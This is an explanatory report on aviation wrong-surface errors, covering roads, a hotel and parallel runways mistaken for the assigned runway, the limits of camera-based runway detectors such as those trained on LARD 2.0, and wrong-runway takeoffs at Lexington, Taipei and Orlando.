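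On a wet night, a pilot may see nothing of a runway but two long, straight rows of lights, and Broadsound Road also had two such rows. It isn't clear from the report whether investigators measured the spacing along the rows or between them. If they measured both surfaces the same way, the road's pattern was a little under half the size of the runway's. A pilot who judged height by the spacing would feel about $65/30\approx2.2$ times as high as the aircraft really was, as when mistaking a small runway for a large one. At 168 feet, the aircraft would have seemed to be at about 360 feet.

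That could help explain how the crew got so low, but nobody can confirm it. The pilots declined to speak to the investigators, apparently on the instructions of their industrial association, and the bureau never established why they chose the road. They should have noticed from their compass that they were heading 33 degrees away from the runway's direction. When the controller asked if they were abandoning the approach, they said no. He then told them they were very low and west of the airport.

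At Adelaide, the crew had reason to look for the runway on their right. The approach to runway 05 followed a track of 035 degrees, which met the extended centreline only 1.5 miles from the airport, and they expected the wind to shift the runway further into the co-pilot's window. They came out of cloud at about 600 feet, saw lights in that window and turned towards them. The lights were probably on the Anzac Highway, according to the ATSB. The captain asked whether the co-pilot could see the glidepath lights. He couldn't, so the captain checked the navigation display and found that the aircraft was well to the right of the approach track.

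The captain looked for a light that a runway should have and a road would not, and when he did not see it, he checked an instrument. The aircraft was still 1.1 nautical miles from the runway and 0.4 nautical miles to the right of its centreline.

### A road wider than the runway

The Jaipur case shows that a road can mislead a crew by day without any lights. *Final Investigation Report on Incident of EGPWS Warning to M/s Indigo Airbus*, from India's Directorate General of Civil Aviation, describes a road that ran parallel to the runway and was 200 feet wide, compared with the runway's 45 metres (148 feet). The captain had not flown to Jaipur for about two years and didn't know the road was there.

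He told the first officer, who was flying the Airbus A320, that he had the runway in sight when they were about 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres) from it. The reported visibility was 5 kilometres, and the low sun was ahead of them. The stretch of road he had picked out was short of the runway, so it was closer and probably easier to see through the haze.

The road's position also explains the low approach better than its width does. The extra width should have led to a higher approach, whereas descending towards a point short of the runway would leave an aircraft low for the runway itself. At 3 nautical miles, the aircraft was at 480 feet, about half the height of a normal 3-degree approach.

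The first officer said more than once that he couldn't see the runway, but kept descending on the captain's instructions. By one account in the report, he saw both the runway and a road at about 500 feet and realised that the captain had mistaken the road for the runway. According to the report's findings, however, the captain spotted the runway after the first officer levelled off. In both accounts, the pilots recognised that they were too low as the automatic terrain warning sounded at 200 feet. The crew had not displayed the ILS as a backup, although company policy advised it. They used it for their second approach and landed safely.

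### When the runway lights don't come on

Two pilots in the United States took roads for runways after failing to find the airport's lights. At Chandler, the pilot of a Cessna 172 tried several times to switch on a private airfield's lights by keying her radio microphone, according to accidents.app, a website that republishes accident records. She lined up with a road, realised her mistake and hit power lines as she climbed away. She was seriously hurt. According to General Aviation News (2023), the official cause was her failure to locate the airport. Members of the airfield said the lights worked when someone activated them shortly afterwards.

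At Spencer, Iowa, a pilot made five ILS approaches to runway 12 and told controllers that the lights didn't seem to come on. He then mistook an east-west highway for the runway. The highway was about 1.5 miles north of the runway's near end and roughly 30 degrees off its heading. According to accidents.app, he swerved because "it looked like we were going to have a collision", then crashed beside the road. The airport manager checked the approach lights and found them working.

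It isn't clear whether either runway was dark at the time. If it was, the road was the only candidate in view, so the pilot didn't choose it over a lit runway. The mistake at Newcastle was different. AAIB's *Reims Cessna F172M, G-MOFO* (2022) reports that a student on his first solo night flight lost sight of the runway, mistook the lights of the A1, a dual carriageway, for the runway's, and drifted off course. He descended by accident while searching for the runway, not to land on the road.

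### What gives a road away

Pilots can miss the features that distinguish a road from a runway. The road at Jaipur had traffic lights, a divider down the middle and bends, and the single row of lights at Mackay would have been odd on a runway. However, a pilot sees only part of a road at a time, and a curved road can have a straight section as long as a runway. Haze may hide the bend, and from far enough away a divider might look like a centreline.

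Moving headlights seem like the clearest giveaway, but they are hard to notice on a road that points at the aircraft. For an aircraft at height $h$ and distance $D$, a car travelling at speed $v$ along the line of sight moves across the view at an angular rate of about

$$\omega\approx\frac{hv}{D^2}$$

radians per second. On a 3-degree approach, an aircraft 5 kilometres out is about 260 metres up. A car at 100 km/h would then shift by about one-sixtieth of a degree each second relative to the street lights, about the limit of normal eyesight. At 2 kilometres the rate is two and a half times as high, but by then the aircraft is only about 105 metres (340 feet) above the ground. An empty road gives no such warning at all.

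Colour is not dependable either. Sodium street lamps are orange and runway edge lights are white, but some street lamps are also white. By day, painted markings would distinguish a runway from a road if the crew could see them, but at Jaipur the crew were looking into the sun.

### Lights that don't belong to a road

At Dublin in August 2007, the crew of an MD-83 airliner with 112 passengers mistook the lights of a 16-storey hotel for those of runway 34. The night was clear, with more than 10 kilometres' visibility. About 5 miles out, the co-pilot told the captain he could see the glidepath lights and began adjusting the heading to keep the hotel in view. Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit (AAIU, 2009) found that the aircraft was only 200 feet higher than the building and 1,700 feet from it when the crew started to climb.

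The hotel had steady red obstacle lights, as the rules required. Glidepath lights are also steady, and they all show red to a crew who are too low, as they would have from this approach path at 5.5 miles. The investigators flew the approach again in a helicopter and found that the hotel closely resembled the runway's approach lighting at night. The owners then changed the lights to flashing red so that they would no longer look like glidepath lights.

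Earlier, 24 aircraft had made the same type of approach to runway 34 with no reported problems, and the next aircraft after the MD-83 landed normally, so resemblance alone can't explain the mistake. The MD-83's crew had prepared for another runway. Still, the AAIU advised anyone assessing a new obstacle or a lit project such as a road near an aerodrome to consider how it will look to pilots at night.

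The evidence is less clear for USAir flight 105, a Boeing 737 that cut through power lines near Kansas City on September 8, 1989. FLYING magazine reports that the first officer mistook street lights on an interstate highway for part of the runway's surroundings, which led the captain to continue descending. The NTSB's *Aircraft Incident Report* (1990) describes a line of about seven bright mercury-vapour lamps, slightly to the right of the extended centreline, and a lit car storage site near the power lines. The aircraft turned right in the last seconds before it hit the power lines, which would fit an attempt to line up with the lamps.

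An NTSB investigator later flew over the area at night and had no difficulty telling the lamps from the runway. But he flew in clear conditions, and on the night of the incident rain was falling at more than an inch an hour at the near end of the runway. The board found that the probable cause was the crew's poor preparation and early descent, and that poor service from controllers contributed. It also raised the question of whether approach charts should mark confusing features near runways.

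Other Australian cases involve lights that don't form a road. In 1988, an Airbus A300 crew at Perth descended out of cloud and couldn't identify the runway because other lights on the ground had confused them. In a 1997 survey, four respondents said the lights of a railway yard at Gladstone, Queensland, could drown out the runway lights and create the illusion of another runway, ATSB reports.

The runways in these night cases often had little lighting to draw pilots' attention from a distance. Those at Adelaide and Perth had no approach lights, and investigators listed no lights other than edge, end, centreline and glidepath lights for those at Mackay and Kansas City. Dublin's runway 34 had a simple set of approach lights with one crossbar. This suggests that pilots are more likely to mistake other lights for the runway when its approach is weakly lit, but confirming this would require counting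 uneventful approaches to similar runways.

### The view from a satellite and from a cockpit

Programs that search satellite images for airports also have to distinguish runways from roads. Because the scale of a satellite image is known, a program can measure each strip. With 10-metre pixels, Jaipur's runway would be about 280 pixels long and 4 or 5 wide, and the road about 6 wide. The program could also trace the road's bends and junctions. The runway's threshold stripes would help little because they are much narrower than a pixel.

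A forward camera's image shows little of that length. From 3 nautical miles away and 480 feet up, the same runway would be about 8 pixels high and 7 wide in the camera view that LARD 2.0 assumes. A road that looks nothing like a runway on a map could therefore appear as a very similar small, tapering patch. A program's false detections on satellite images are poor evidence of how often a cockpit system would detect a road as a runway.

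Detectors trained on LARD's satellite-based views have probably had some practice in rejecting roads, because the views show the real surroundings of airports and any box around an unlabelled road counts as an error. However, the views don't include street lights at night. As with taxiways, LARD's test scores don't show separately how often detectors mistake roads for runways.

A single-frame detector would not benefit from the movement of traffic on a road, because noticing it requires comparing frames. In the 5-kilometre example above, a car would take about four seconds to move one pixel in LARD 2.0's view.

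The later stage that calculates the aircraft's position might be better at telling a road from a runway, because it needs four corners and a road has no definite ends. If the system placed the far corners where the road faded into haze or disappeared behind a bend, those points might shift along the ground as the aircraft approached, whereas a runway's corners would stay fixed. The system could detect this shift by comparing successive estimates, unless it had placed the corners at a fixed feature such as a junction or the end of a row of street lights. Researchers could test this idea on simulated approaches to a straight road.

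### Roads or taxiways?

In recorded cases, pilots mistake taxiways for runways much more often than they mistake roads. Derrick and colleagues found 116 taxiway landings, about 20 a year. The road cases here span more than three decades and four continents, and none ended in a normal landing on the road.

Part of the gap comes from how authorities classify the events. ATSB files the Adelaide incident under wrong-runway events but the Mackay one under "Miscellaneous - Other". DGCA calls the Jaipur event a narrowly avoided collision with terrain. A search for wrong-surface events could miss Mackay and Jaipur. Taxiway cases are easier to classify. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A14W0127* describes one in which a Canadian North Boeing 737 lined up with taxiway J at Fort McMurray, Alberta.

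Some road events are also first reported as something else. The Jaipur crew's approach was first reported as a go-around after a terrain warning, so nobody removed the cockpit voice recorder. The Dublin event was initially put down to confusion over runway lights and not treated as serious. Investigators took it up only after radio stations reported a low-flying airliner the next day.

Even allowing for under-reporting, completed landings on roads by mistake are probably rarer than those on taxiways. About 20 road landings a year would have to go unrecorded to match the taxiway figure from Derrick and colleagues, and an aircraft on a public road is hard to overlook. The comparison is much less certain for mistakes that pilots correct several miles out. A pilot who briefly steers towards a highway and then sees the runway may have nothing to report, and a controller may notice only a small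 deviation from the approach.

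## Can a detector tell which runway the aircraft is cleared to use?

On the afternoon of September 25, 2024, an Envoy Air Embraer 170 with 68 people aboard was cleared to land on runway 10C at Chicago O'Hare but landed on 10L, a parallel runway 1,200 feet away. Visibility was 10 miles. If a learned detector had labeled 10L as a runway, the label would have been correct, so better detection alone would not have prevented this landing.

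FlightGlobal reports that the crew had planned for runway 27R, then expected 9L, then 10R, and finally got 10C. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024), the approach controller told them to fly a heading of 060 degrees to intercept 10C's localizer. They read back 090, and the controller corrected them. The captain had loaded the ILS approach for 10C but wasn't receiving the identifier, the coded signal that confirms which transmitter a receiver has picked up. He reloaded the approach and tried tuning by hand, but neither worked, and the crew continued by eye. They didn't tell the controllers about the problem.

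According to the NTSB's final analysis, reproduced in AeroInside's *Envoy E170 at Chicago on Sep 25th 2024, landed on wrong runway*, the flight recorder showed that one radio was on the correct frequency, 108.95, for four seconds. During those four seconds, the displays showed the correct course to the right of the aircraft and above it. The radio then stayed on 108.4 for the rest of the flight, while the other radio was on 113.0, which is not an ILS frequency.

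A heading of 060 is about 40 degrees to the left of runway 10C's heading, so the aircraft was crossing the approach from south to north. The course to 10C should have been on its left until the aircraft reached that course. If the course was already on the right, the aircraft had probably flown through it, and the next runway to the north was 10L. The display may not have alarmed the pilots, because a course off to one side is normal during an intercept.

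The NTSB blamed plan continuation bias for the crew's misidentification of the runway. It listed the decision to continue without the right frequency as a contributing factor, along with the tower controller's failure to tell the crew after seeing the error.

In a similar landing at Delhi on November 23, 2025, an Ariana Afghan Airlines Airbus A310 had clearance for runway 29L but landed on 29R, where controllers had just instructed an Air India A320neo to depart. FlightGlobal's *Ariana Afghan A310 lands on wrong runway in Delhi amid poor visibility* cites a preliminary report from Indian investigators. The crew told controllers that they had lost the ILS 4 nautical miles from touchdown and couldn't tell the two runways apart in the poor visibility. Runway 29R's approach lights and glidepath lights were off because it wasn't in use for landings, so the crew didn't simply follow the more fully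 lit approach.

Both crews had read back their clearances correctly, but without a localizer they had to match the runway's name to a strip of pavement by eye.

### Why the picture seldom settles it

A detector has the same problem, because a runway's name is the hardest thing about it to see. In the camera view that LARD 2.0 assumes, a runway of width $W$ at distance $d$ is about $887W/d$ pixels wide. A painted letter lies flat on the ground, so the camera sees it foreshortened. If the letter has length $L$ and the aircraft is at height $h$, it is only about $887hL/d^2$ pixels tall. The painted numbers and letters are about 18 metres long and 6 metres wide. At 1,500 metres and a height of 300 feet (91 metres), that gives

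$$887\times\frac{91\times18}{1500^2}\approx0.65\text{ pixels}$$

The table applies the same formulas to a normal 3-degree approach, assuming that the letter is about 70 metres beyond the threshold. The gap between parallel runways is San Francisco's, which the airport's website gives as 750 feet, or 229 metres.

| Distance from threshold | 45 m runway, width | 23 m taxiway, width | Gap between runways 229 m apart | Painted letter, height |
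|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 6.7 pixels | 3.4 pixels | 34 pixels | 0.1 pixels |
| 3,000 m | 13 pixels | 7 pixels | 68 pixels | 0.3 pixels |
| 1,500 m | 27 pixels | 14 pixels | 135 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| 280 m | 143 pixels | 73 pixels | Neighbour's near end out of frame | 4 pixels |

The image can easily show two separate runways, even at 6,000 metres. But it contains almost no information about which runway is which until the last few hundred metres, and even then four pixels may not be enough to tell an L from a C. A pilot does somewhat better, because at a distance of 1,500 metres and a height of 300 feet, the letter is about two and a half times as tall as the smallest detail that normal eyesight can resolve. This fits the Delta 521 crew's estimate that they read "28R" at about 300 feet.

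A longer lens could make the letter 10 pixels tall at 1,500 metres, but it would narrow the same sensor's view to 4.3 degrees. At that distance the view would be about 112 metres across, too narrow to include both of San Francisco's runways. Engineers could avoid this by adding a second camera or using a sensor nearly 16,000 pixels wide. But at 140 knots, an aircraft 1,500 metres from the threshold is 21 seconds away from it, so reading the letter would be a late check rather than a way to choose a runway.

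Real approaches often have more than one runway in view. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, trained a detector on 6,730 real approach images from 95 airports. The images average 1.49 labelled runways each, with a maximum of four. If every image has at least one, then between 16 and 49 percent have more than one. The detector marks each runway's four corners and five of its lines, because the lines often remain in view after the near corners have left the frame. It assigns each line to a particular runway and a role, such as the left edge. This prevents the position calculation from combining the left edge of 10L with the right edge of 10C, but the detector doesn't identify which runway is 10C.

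### Which runways should a detector report?

Researchers have to decide whether detecting a second runway in the picture counts as correct. A student team at Carnegie Mellon University reports that most of its network's false detections were either extremely distant runways or another runway at the same airport. Presumably the labels covered only one runway, so detecting any other real runway counted as an error.

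Bougacha and colleagues designed LARD 2.0 around this problem because airports with two or more runways handle 80 percent of commercial traffic. They began with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept 260 with usable imagery. The dataset has about 110,000 images from Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane and Flight Simulator. Half of the airports appear only in the test set, so a detector can't score well by memorizing particular airports.

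For each image, a program checks whether the aircraft is inside the approach cone of each runway that could be in view. The cone runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold and extends 3 degrees to either side, with further limits on descent angle and on the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw. If the aircraft is within all the limits, the runway gets a full label. If it exceeds a limit but stays within twice its value, the runway gets an "extended" label.

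Suppose an aircraft is on the centreline of one runway and there is a parallel one a distance $s$ away, with its near end level. The aircraft is also within the sideways limits of the neighbour's cone as long as its distance is at least

$$d=\frac{s}{\tan3^\circ}$$

For San Francisco, this is about 4,370 metres. Doubling the limit to 6 degrees gives the edge of the extended band.

| Label of the neighbouring runway | San Francisco, 229 m apart | O'Hare 10L and 10C, 366 m apart |
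|---|---|---|
| Full | 6,000 to 4,370 m | Never |
| Extended | 4,370 to 2,180 m | 6,000 to 3,480 m |
| None | Closer than 2,180 m | Closer than 3,480 m |

The labels therefore depend on where the aircraft is, not on where it has clearance to land. Envoy's crew were lined up with 10L. In a LARD 2.0 image of that approach, 10L would have the full label, while 10C would have an extended label at first and then none. A detector that boxed 10L, the wrong runway, and ignored 10C, the right one, would get a perfect score. This is reasonable for a test of detection, but it means a system can't simply land on the runway its detector reports with most confidence.

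Choosing the runway straight ahead has the same flaw. In April 2026, a Republic Airways jet cleared for runway 31L at New York's JFK airport flew through its approach course towards the path of an aircraft landing on 31R. The two came within about half a mile of each other, according to CNN's *Pilots take evasive action as two planes landing at JFK get dangerously close* (2026). Both crews broke off their approaches and later landed safely, so this was an overshoot rather than a wrong-surface landing. A camera system that picked the runway ahead could have switched to 31R as the jet crossed its approach course, then guided the jet to that runway.

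### Can training teach a detector to ignore the neighbour?

Bougacha and colleagues trained two detectors with the same design and settings. One had only runways inside the cone as targets, while the other also had runways in the extended band. The test images contained 53,610 runways inside the cone and 8,178 in the band.

| Targets in training | Extended runways found | AP, cone only | AP, cone and band | Extended score |
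|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone only | 4,632 (57%) | 69.7 | 65.0 | 68.8 |
| Cone and band | 7,808 (95%) | 62.7 | 69.4 | 69.8 |

The detector trained only on runways inside the cone still found more than half of those just outside it, although its training had treated them as background. This isn't surprising, because a runway at 3.5 degrees looks almost exactly like one at 2.5 degrees, which gives a network little basis for accepting one and rejecting the other. This kind of training doesn't reliably remove the neighbouring runway from the output.

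Each detector did better on the test that matched its own training, which makes the ordinary scores hard to compare. The extended score is meant to fix this. If $I$ is the set of runways inside the cone and $E$ the set in the band, it is

$$\text{e-mAP}=\max_{J\subseteq E}\ \text{AP}(I\cup J)$$

Given the detector's output, the scoring program counts whichever extended runways produce the best score. Suppose 28R is inside the cone and 28L is just outside it. A detector that boxes both makes a false detection on the cone-only test, and one that boxes only 28R misses a runway on the combined test, but both get a perfect extended score.

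This is a fair way to compare detectors near an arbitrary boundary, but the score doesn't penalize an error that matters for choosing a runway. If the aircraft is cleared for 28L, the detector that boxed only 28R has missed the runway it needed, and its score doesn't drop. If a later stage of the system chooses the runway, the detector trained on both sets looks like the better choice despite its lower AP on the cone-only test, because that stage can't select a runway the detector left out.

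The second detector also produced more boxes, 100,504 against 80,002. The extra boxes, like the first detector's, are not necessarily false alarms. The paper doesn't give the confidence threshold used for either total, and a working system would discard low-confidence boxes.

### Getting the name from the clearance

The image doesn't show which runway the aircraft is cleared to use, so the runway's name has to come from the clearance. The crew can enter it in the flight computer, or the controller can send it by data link, as a text message that goes straight to the aircraft's systems.

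At O'Hare, the captain loaded the approach to the correct runway, 10C, and told the tower that they were on the visual approach to it. A camera system that took the runway's name from the flight computer would therefore have searched for the correct runway.

A system that relies on a runway entry is more likely to fail when the runway changes late. Envoy's crew had expected three other runways before they got 10C, and an old entry could have been left in place after any of those changes. At Atlanta in 2009, the Delta crew had prepared for runway 27L but accepted 27R less than two minutes before landing. A system still set for 27L would have searched for the wrong runway and might well have found it. Data link would prevent mishearing and typing errors, but if a controller later changed the runway by voice, the old message would remain in the system until somebody replaced it.

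With the right name entered, the system still has to match it to one of the boxes.

### Satellite position and a stored map

The most direct way to identify the runway in view is to compare the aircraft's position with the runways' known positions. Suppose an aircraft approaching San Francisco is lined up with the only runway its camera shows. The aircraft is on 28R's centreline if that runway is 28R, and 229 metres to the left of it if the runway is 28L. A satellite receiver is normally accurate to within several metres, which is easily enough to separate the two. The system would choose wrongly only if the satellite position were off by more than half the distance between the runways, or about 114 metres at San Francisco and 183 metres at O'Hare.

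Errors of that size are unlikely in normal operation, but jamming can remove the satellite signal and spoofing (transmitting a false one) can shift the position. The worst case would be a sideways shift of 229 metres, which would make the system mistake 28L for 28R. The position it calculated from the picture would then agree with the false satellite position, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

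A simpler system might predict where the cleared runway should appear in the image and choose the detected box nearest to that position. It would also need to know exactly where the camera is pointing. From 6,000 metres away, San Francisco's runways appear 2.2 degrees apart, so a heading error of a little over 1 degree could make the system mistake one for the other if only one was visible. From 1,500 metres, the error would have to exceed 4 degrees.

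Both methods depend on a stored map of the runways, which can be wrong. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners and found that its coordinates were typically a few metres off, and sometimes more where an airport had repainted its markings. They corrected the coordinates using overhead images and a detector trained to find the threshold stripes. Errors of a few metres would spoil a precise landing, but they wouldn't cause either method to confuse two runways 229 metres apart.

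An outdated name would be much worse, because a map from before Seattle renamed its runways would match a clearance for 16R to what is now 16C, even though all its coordinates were still accurate. Sources can also disagree about a runway's dimensions. Boeing's *san francisco*, a page of airport data, lists 28L as 10,602 feet long, 11 percent shorter than 28R, whereas other figures put the difference at about 4 percent. One of these figures may be out of date or leave out part of the pavement. A system that relied on length to tell the two runways apart would need the correct figure.

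A good map can also reveal a false detection. If the camera system mistook taxiway Tango at Seattle for runway 16C, the calculated position would differ from the satellite position by the distance between the taxiway and the runway, which published estimates put at 400 to 600 feet. No runway on the map would fit the detection, so the system could reject it.

### The localizer

A localizer can identify its runway without a map, a satellite or a clear view, so it could also check the camera system's choice.

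The localizer did little to prevent these errors, mostly because the crews weren't receiving its signal. The Delhi crew reported losing the signal, and at Atlanta the localizer for the cleared runway was off. At San Francisco, Air Canada's crew never tuned it. Their approach came from a database prepared for United Airlines, and the flight computer's manufacturer told the NTSB that the entry had no frequency for the computer to tune automatically.

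Automatic tuning would remove the step that the Air Canada crew missed, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Envoy's captain expected the frequency to tune itself and spent part of the approach trying to find out why it hadn't. Both the Envoy and the Delhi crews continued by eye after losing the ILS, whereas engineers could require a camera system to withhold its guidance when an expected localizer is missing. This would lead to more go-arounds, and engineers would still need another method for runways that have no localizer.

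### Left-to-right order

If a detector boxes all three runways numbered 10 at O'Hare, it can identify 10C as the one in the middle, which is the rule pilots use. The rule needs no radio signal and almost no map, but it works only if the set of boxes is complete and correct.

The rule of choosing the right-hand one of two runways can fail when one is closed, as 28L was at San Francisco. A detector would probably not find 28L at night with the runway's lights off. The system would then have only one box, and it should stop there. If the detector had also boxed taxiway C, the system would have two boxes and the rule would select the taxiway. The Air Canada captain made the same mistake, taking 28R for 28L and taxiway C for 28R. By day, the closed runway would still be visible, and the left-to-right order would hold as long as the detector boxed a runway marked with an X.

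A detector can also miss a runway for less unusual reasons. Haze may hide the runway, as it might have at Delhi, or the runway may be outside the frame. While Envoy's aircraft was on its heading of 060, the airport would have been roughly 40 degrees to the right of the nose, and LARD 2.0's camera covers only 30 degrees to each side. The detector may also have learned to leave the runway out. A detector trained only on runways inside the cone is supposed to stop reporting San Francisco's neighbouring runway at 4,370 metres, but from then on it reports that runway unpredictably, so a system that counted its boxes would sometimes get two and sometimes one on the same approach.

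The letters don't always cover every parallel runway, either, as with Miami's 8L, 8R and 9.

Spacing can make the order more reliable. At Seattle, where the gaps between the three runways differ, two boxes could be enough to show which pair is in view if the system has a map with the distances. The system should also have the current closures, and make no choice when the number of boxes doesn't match the expected number of runways. *FAA Limits Parallel Approaches in San Francisco* (AirlineGeeks, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the FAA stopped pilots from flying side-by-side visual approaches to San Francisco's parallel runways, even in clear weather. Aircraft now have to fly staggered approaches, which should make a drift towards the neighbouring runway less dangerous, but both runways will still appear in the image.

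### When every source agrees on the wrong runway

These methods fail for different reasons, which is a reason to combine them. Spoofing satellite signals doesn't affect a localizer, and a closed runway doesn't affect a satellite position. On Envoy's approach, a satellite position and a map would have shown the aircraft about 366 metres left of 10C's centreline, even with both radios on the wrong frequencies.

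But most of these checks depend on the runway the crew entered. Suppose that a controller clears an aircraft to land on 10C and the crew enters 10L. The flight computer tunes 10L's localizer, the map supplies 10L's coordinates, and the system picks the left-hand box. The satellite position then matches the picture, and the localizer is centred, but this shows only that the aircraft is lined up with 10L. Catching the mistake would require either a separate copy of the clearance, such as a data-link message that the crew can't overwrite, or a controller who notices where the aircraft is going and tells the crew.

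## What do takeoffs from the wrong runway show about perception on the ground?

The crashes of Comair flight 5191 and Singapore Airlines flight 006 killed 132 people in total. Both crews knew which runway to use, but they turned onto a different one a short distance before it and tried to take off.

### Lexington: the first runway on the route

Before dawn on August 27, 2006, a Comair regional jet with 50 people aboard was taxiing to runway 22 at Blue Grass Airport in Lexington, Kentucky. The route crossed the end of a shorter runway, 26. The table combines figures from the NTSB, Plane & Pilot and the FAA's page of lessons from the accident, *Bombardier CL-600-2B19*.

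| | Runway 22 | Runway 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 7,003 ft | 3,501 ft |
| Width of pavement | 150 ft | 150 ft |
| Width between painted edges | 150 ft | 75 ft |
| Magnetic heading | 227° | 266° |
| Lights | Edge lights, some of them out the night before | None |
| Intended use | Airliners | Mainly light aircraft, in daylight |

The jet needed 3,744 feet to reach the speed at which the pilots could raise the nose, 243 feet more than runway 26 had. Only the first officer survived after it ran off the end, hit an earth bank and then trees, and burned.

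The crew could have caught the mistake from their heading. Each pilot had set a heading bug, a marker on the heading display, to 227 degrees for runway 22. When the captain handed over the controls on runway 26, the aircraft was pointing to 266 degrees, so the marker was 39 degrees to the left of the aircraft's heading instead of lined up with it. The engines sped up about seven seconds later.

They had also just spent 50 seconds stopped beside runway 26. Their taxi instruction allowed them to cross it without stopping, so the stop suggests they thought they had reached 22. According to the FAA, they could have seen the sign and painted number for 26, the taxiway lights continuing on the other side, and the sign for 22 in the distance. For part of that time the first officer was talking to the passengers and finishing a checklist. He then told the controller they were ready, and the controller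 cleared them for takeoff, but neither of them named a runway.

Eleven seconds after the engines sped up, the first officer said it "is weird with no lights", and the captain agreed. A rough calculation from speeds recorded later in the takeoff puts the jet at 60 to 65 knots at that moment, with less than 1,000 feet of runway used, so it could still have stopped. But the first officer already had an explanation for the darkness, because before leaving the gate he had noted that the lights at the end of runway 22 were out and recalled seeing lights "out all over the place" on a recent night. The NTSB concluded that confirmation bias had probably influenced both pilots, and that by the time they recognised a problem, they could no longer stop on the runway.

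Construction had changed the taxi route a week earlier. The airport had closed the old end of taxiway A, put barricades with flashing red lights on it and given its name to a connecting taxiway. The crew's chart had the old names, and the closure notice was missing from their paperwork. Beyond the stopping line for runway 26, the painted taxiway line split into three. The left branch led onto 26, the middle to 22 and the right to the closed pavement.

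The NTSB ruled out the missing notice as a factor and thought the altered taxiway probably wasn't one either. The FAA is less definite, and lists the construction changes alongside layout features that make wrong-runway takeoffs more likely, such as runway ends close together. Some evidence supports the NTSB's view: two other regional jets had followed the same route minutes before without difficulty, and investigators found no reports of trouble from the previous week. But this doesn't rule out a small effect. If the layout misled one crew in 500, two crews in a row would still taxi correctly 99.6 percent of the time.

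The painted width is also weaker evidence against the crew than it seems. The pavement on runway 26 was as wide as on runway 22, and only white lines marked the narrower usable strip. On a moonless night, the pilots would have had to notice those lines by the aircraft's own lights.

### Taipei: green lights onto a closed runway

Singapore Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 179 people aboard, was leaving Taipei for Los Angeles on the night of October 31, 2000, as a typhoon approached. It had clearance to take off from runway 05L. The parallel runway, 05R, had construction equipment and pits partway along it, and pilots could use it only for taxiing. The crew knew this, according to the Aviation Safety Council's *Crash on a partially closed runway during takeoff, Singapore Airlines Flight 006* (2002), Taiwan's official report.

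To reach 05L, the crew had to turn right from taxiway NP onto taxiway N1, go straight past the end of 05R, and turn onto 05L. Instead, the captain made one continuous 180-degree turn onto 05R. The 747 hit the equipment during its takeoff run, and 83 people died.

Green centreline lights led him round the turn onto 05R. They were there because aircraft used that runway as a taxiway, and they were much easier to see than the lights leading to 05L. The standard required 16 lights, 7.5 metres apart, on the straight part of N1, but there were only four, at 30, 55, 116 and 138 metres. If the council measured those distances from the start of the segment, the largest gap was 61 metres, about eight times the standard spacing. Four days later, investigators found that one light just past the turn was out and the next was dim, but they couldn't tell whether either had been working on the night.

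The painted line was broken too, stopping 12 metres before the threshold markings of 05R and resuming 12 metres after them. An observer who followed the clearest line would therefore have ended up on the closed runway.

Nothing at the entrance to 05R warned the crew that it was closed for takeoff. A barrier there would have blocked aircraft that still had to taxi through. International standards required closure markings beside the construction area, but not near the threshold, where they might have stopped this crew. The airport also lacked runway guard lights and stop bars (rows of red lights across a taxiway, which controllers switch off to let an aircraft pass). The barriers around the work itself were concrete, although the standards called for ones that break on impact.

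The crew had evidence that they were on the wrong runway. The centreline lights on 05R were green, its edge lights were most likely off, and its width was different from 05L's. The cockpit also had a para-visual display, which showed that the aircraft was not lined up with 05L's localizer. Hannon, a FlightGlobal reporter, wrote that the captain ignored hints from both first officers to use this display and relied on what he could see. The aircraft's approved manual described using the display to confirm that the aircraft was in position for takeoff, but the airline had no procedure for doing so.

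Comparing headings would have exposed the mistake at Lexington, but it was of little use once the 747 had lined up, because 05L and 05R are parallel. The heading could have warned the pilots only during the turn, when they should have stopped turning after 90 degrees and gone straight ahead.

### Where Taiwan and Singapore disagreed

Investigators and airline executives from Singapore called the Taiwanese report incomplete and biased against the pilots, according to the Taipei Times (2002). In a press release, the Singapore Government described the accident as a symptom of a worldwide problem of confusion between runways and taxiways. Singapore Airlines' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Reports*, a statement on both the Taiwanese report and a separate report led by Singapore's transport ministry, attributes the accident to several possible factors involving the crew, the controllers, the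 airport and the weather.

Doyle and Learmount reported that Singapore also criticised how Taiwan ran the investigation. The council let foreign teams take part in most of the work but excluded them from its deliberations on causes.

The airline generally accepted the facts in both reports, and most of the argument was about how much weight to give them. The Aviation Safety Council sorted its main findings into those "related to probable causes" and those "related to risk". The first group mainly covers the weather and the crew's actions. The council put the missing stop bars, the widely spaced lights and the lack of warnings at 05R in the second group because it did not consider them sufficient to have caused the crew's error.

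That test is demanding for a light or a sign, because hardly any airport fault is enough by itself to make a crew choose the wrong runway, even if it makes the difference on a particular night. The council's division between probable causes and risks is also hard to maintain. It includes among the probable causes that the conspicuous lights leading onto 05R drew the captain's attention, but it lists the spacing that made them more conspicuous than the lights to 05L only as a risk. Singapore therefore had a good argument for giving the airport more prominence. That argument doesn't clear the crew, because none of the three pilots checked the route on the chart during the turn or said aloud which runway they had entered.

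### Orlando and Brussels: takeoffs begun on taxiways

Crews have recently made similar mistakes without a typhoon or a closed runway. At 9:30 a.m. on March 20, 2025, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 with 158 people aboard began its takeoff at Orlando, Florida, on taxiway H instead of the parallel runway 17R. Visibility was 10 miles, according to weather reports reproduced in AeroInside's *Southwest B738 at Orlando on Mar 20th 2025* (2025).

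According to View from the Wing's summary of the NTSB report, the captain saw the red sign for 17R as the aircraft crossed another taxiway, and called the runway "verified" before he had reached it. He then asked the first officer to confirm that a checklist was complete. While the first officer was looking at the panel, the captain turned onto the taxiway and applied takeoff thrust. The first officer looked up, saw where they were and called for him to stop, just as the controller cancelled the clearance. The aircraft had reached 66 knots and covered about 800 feet.

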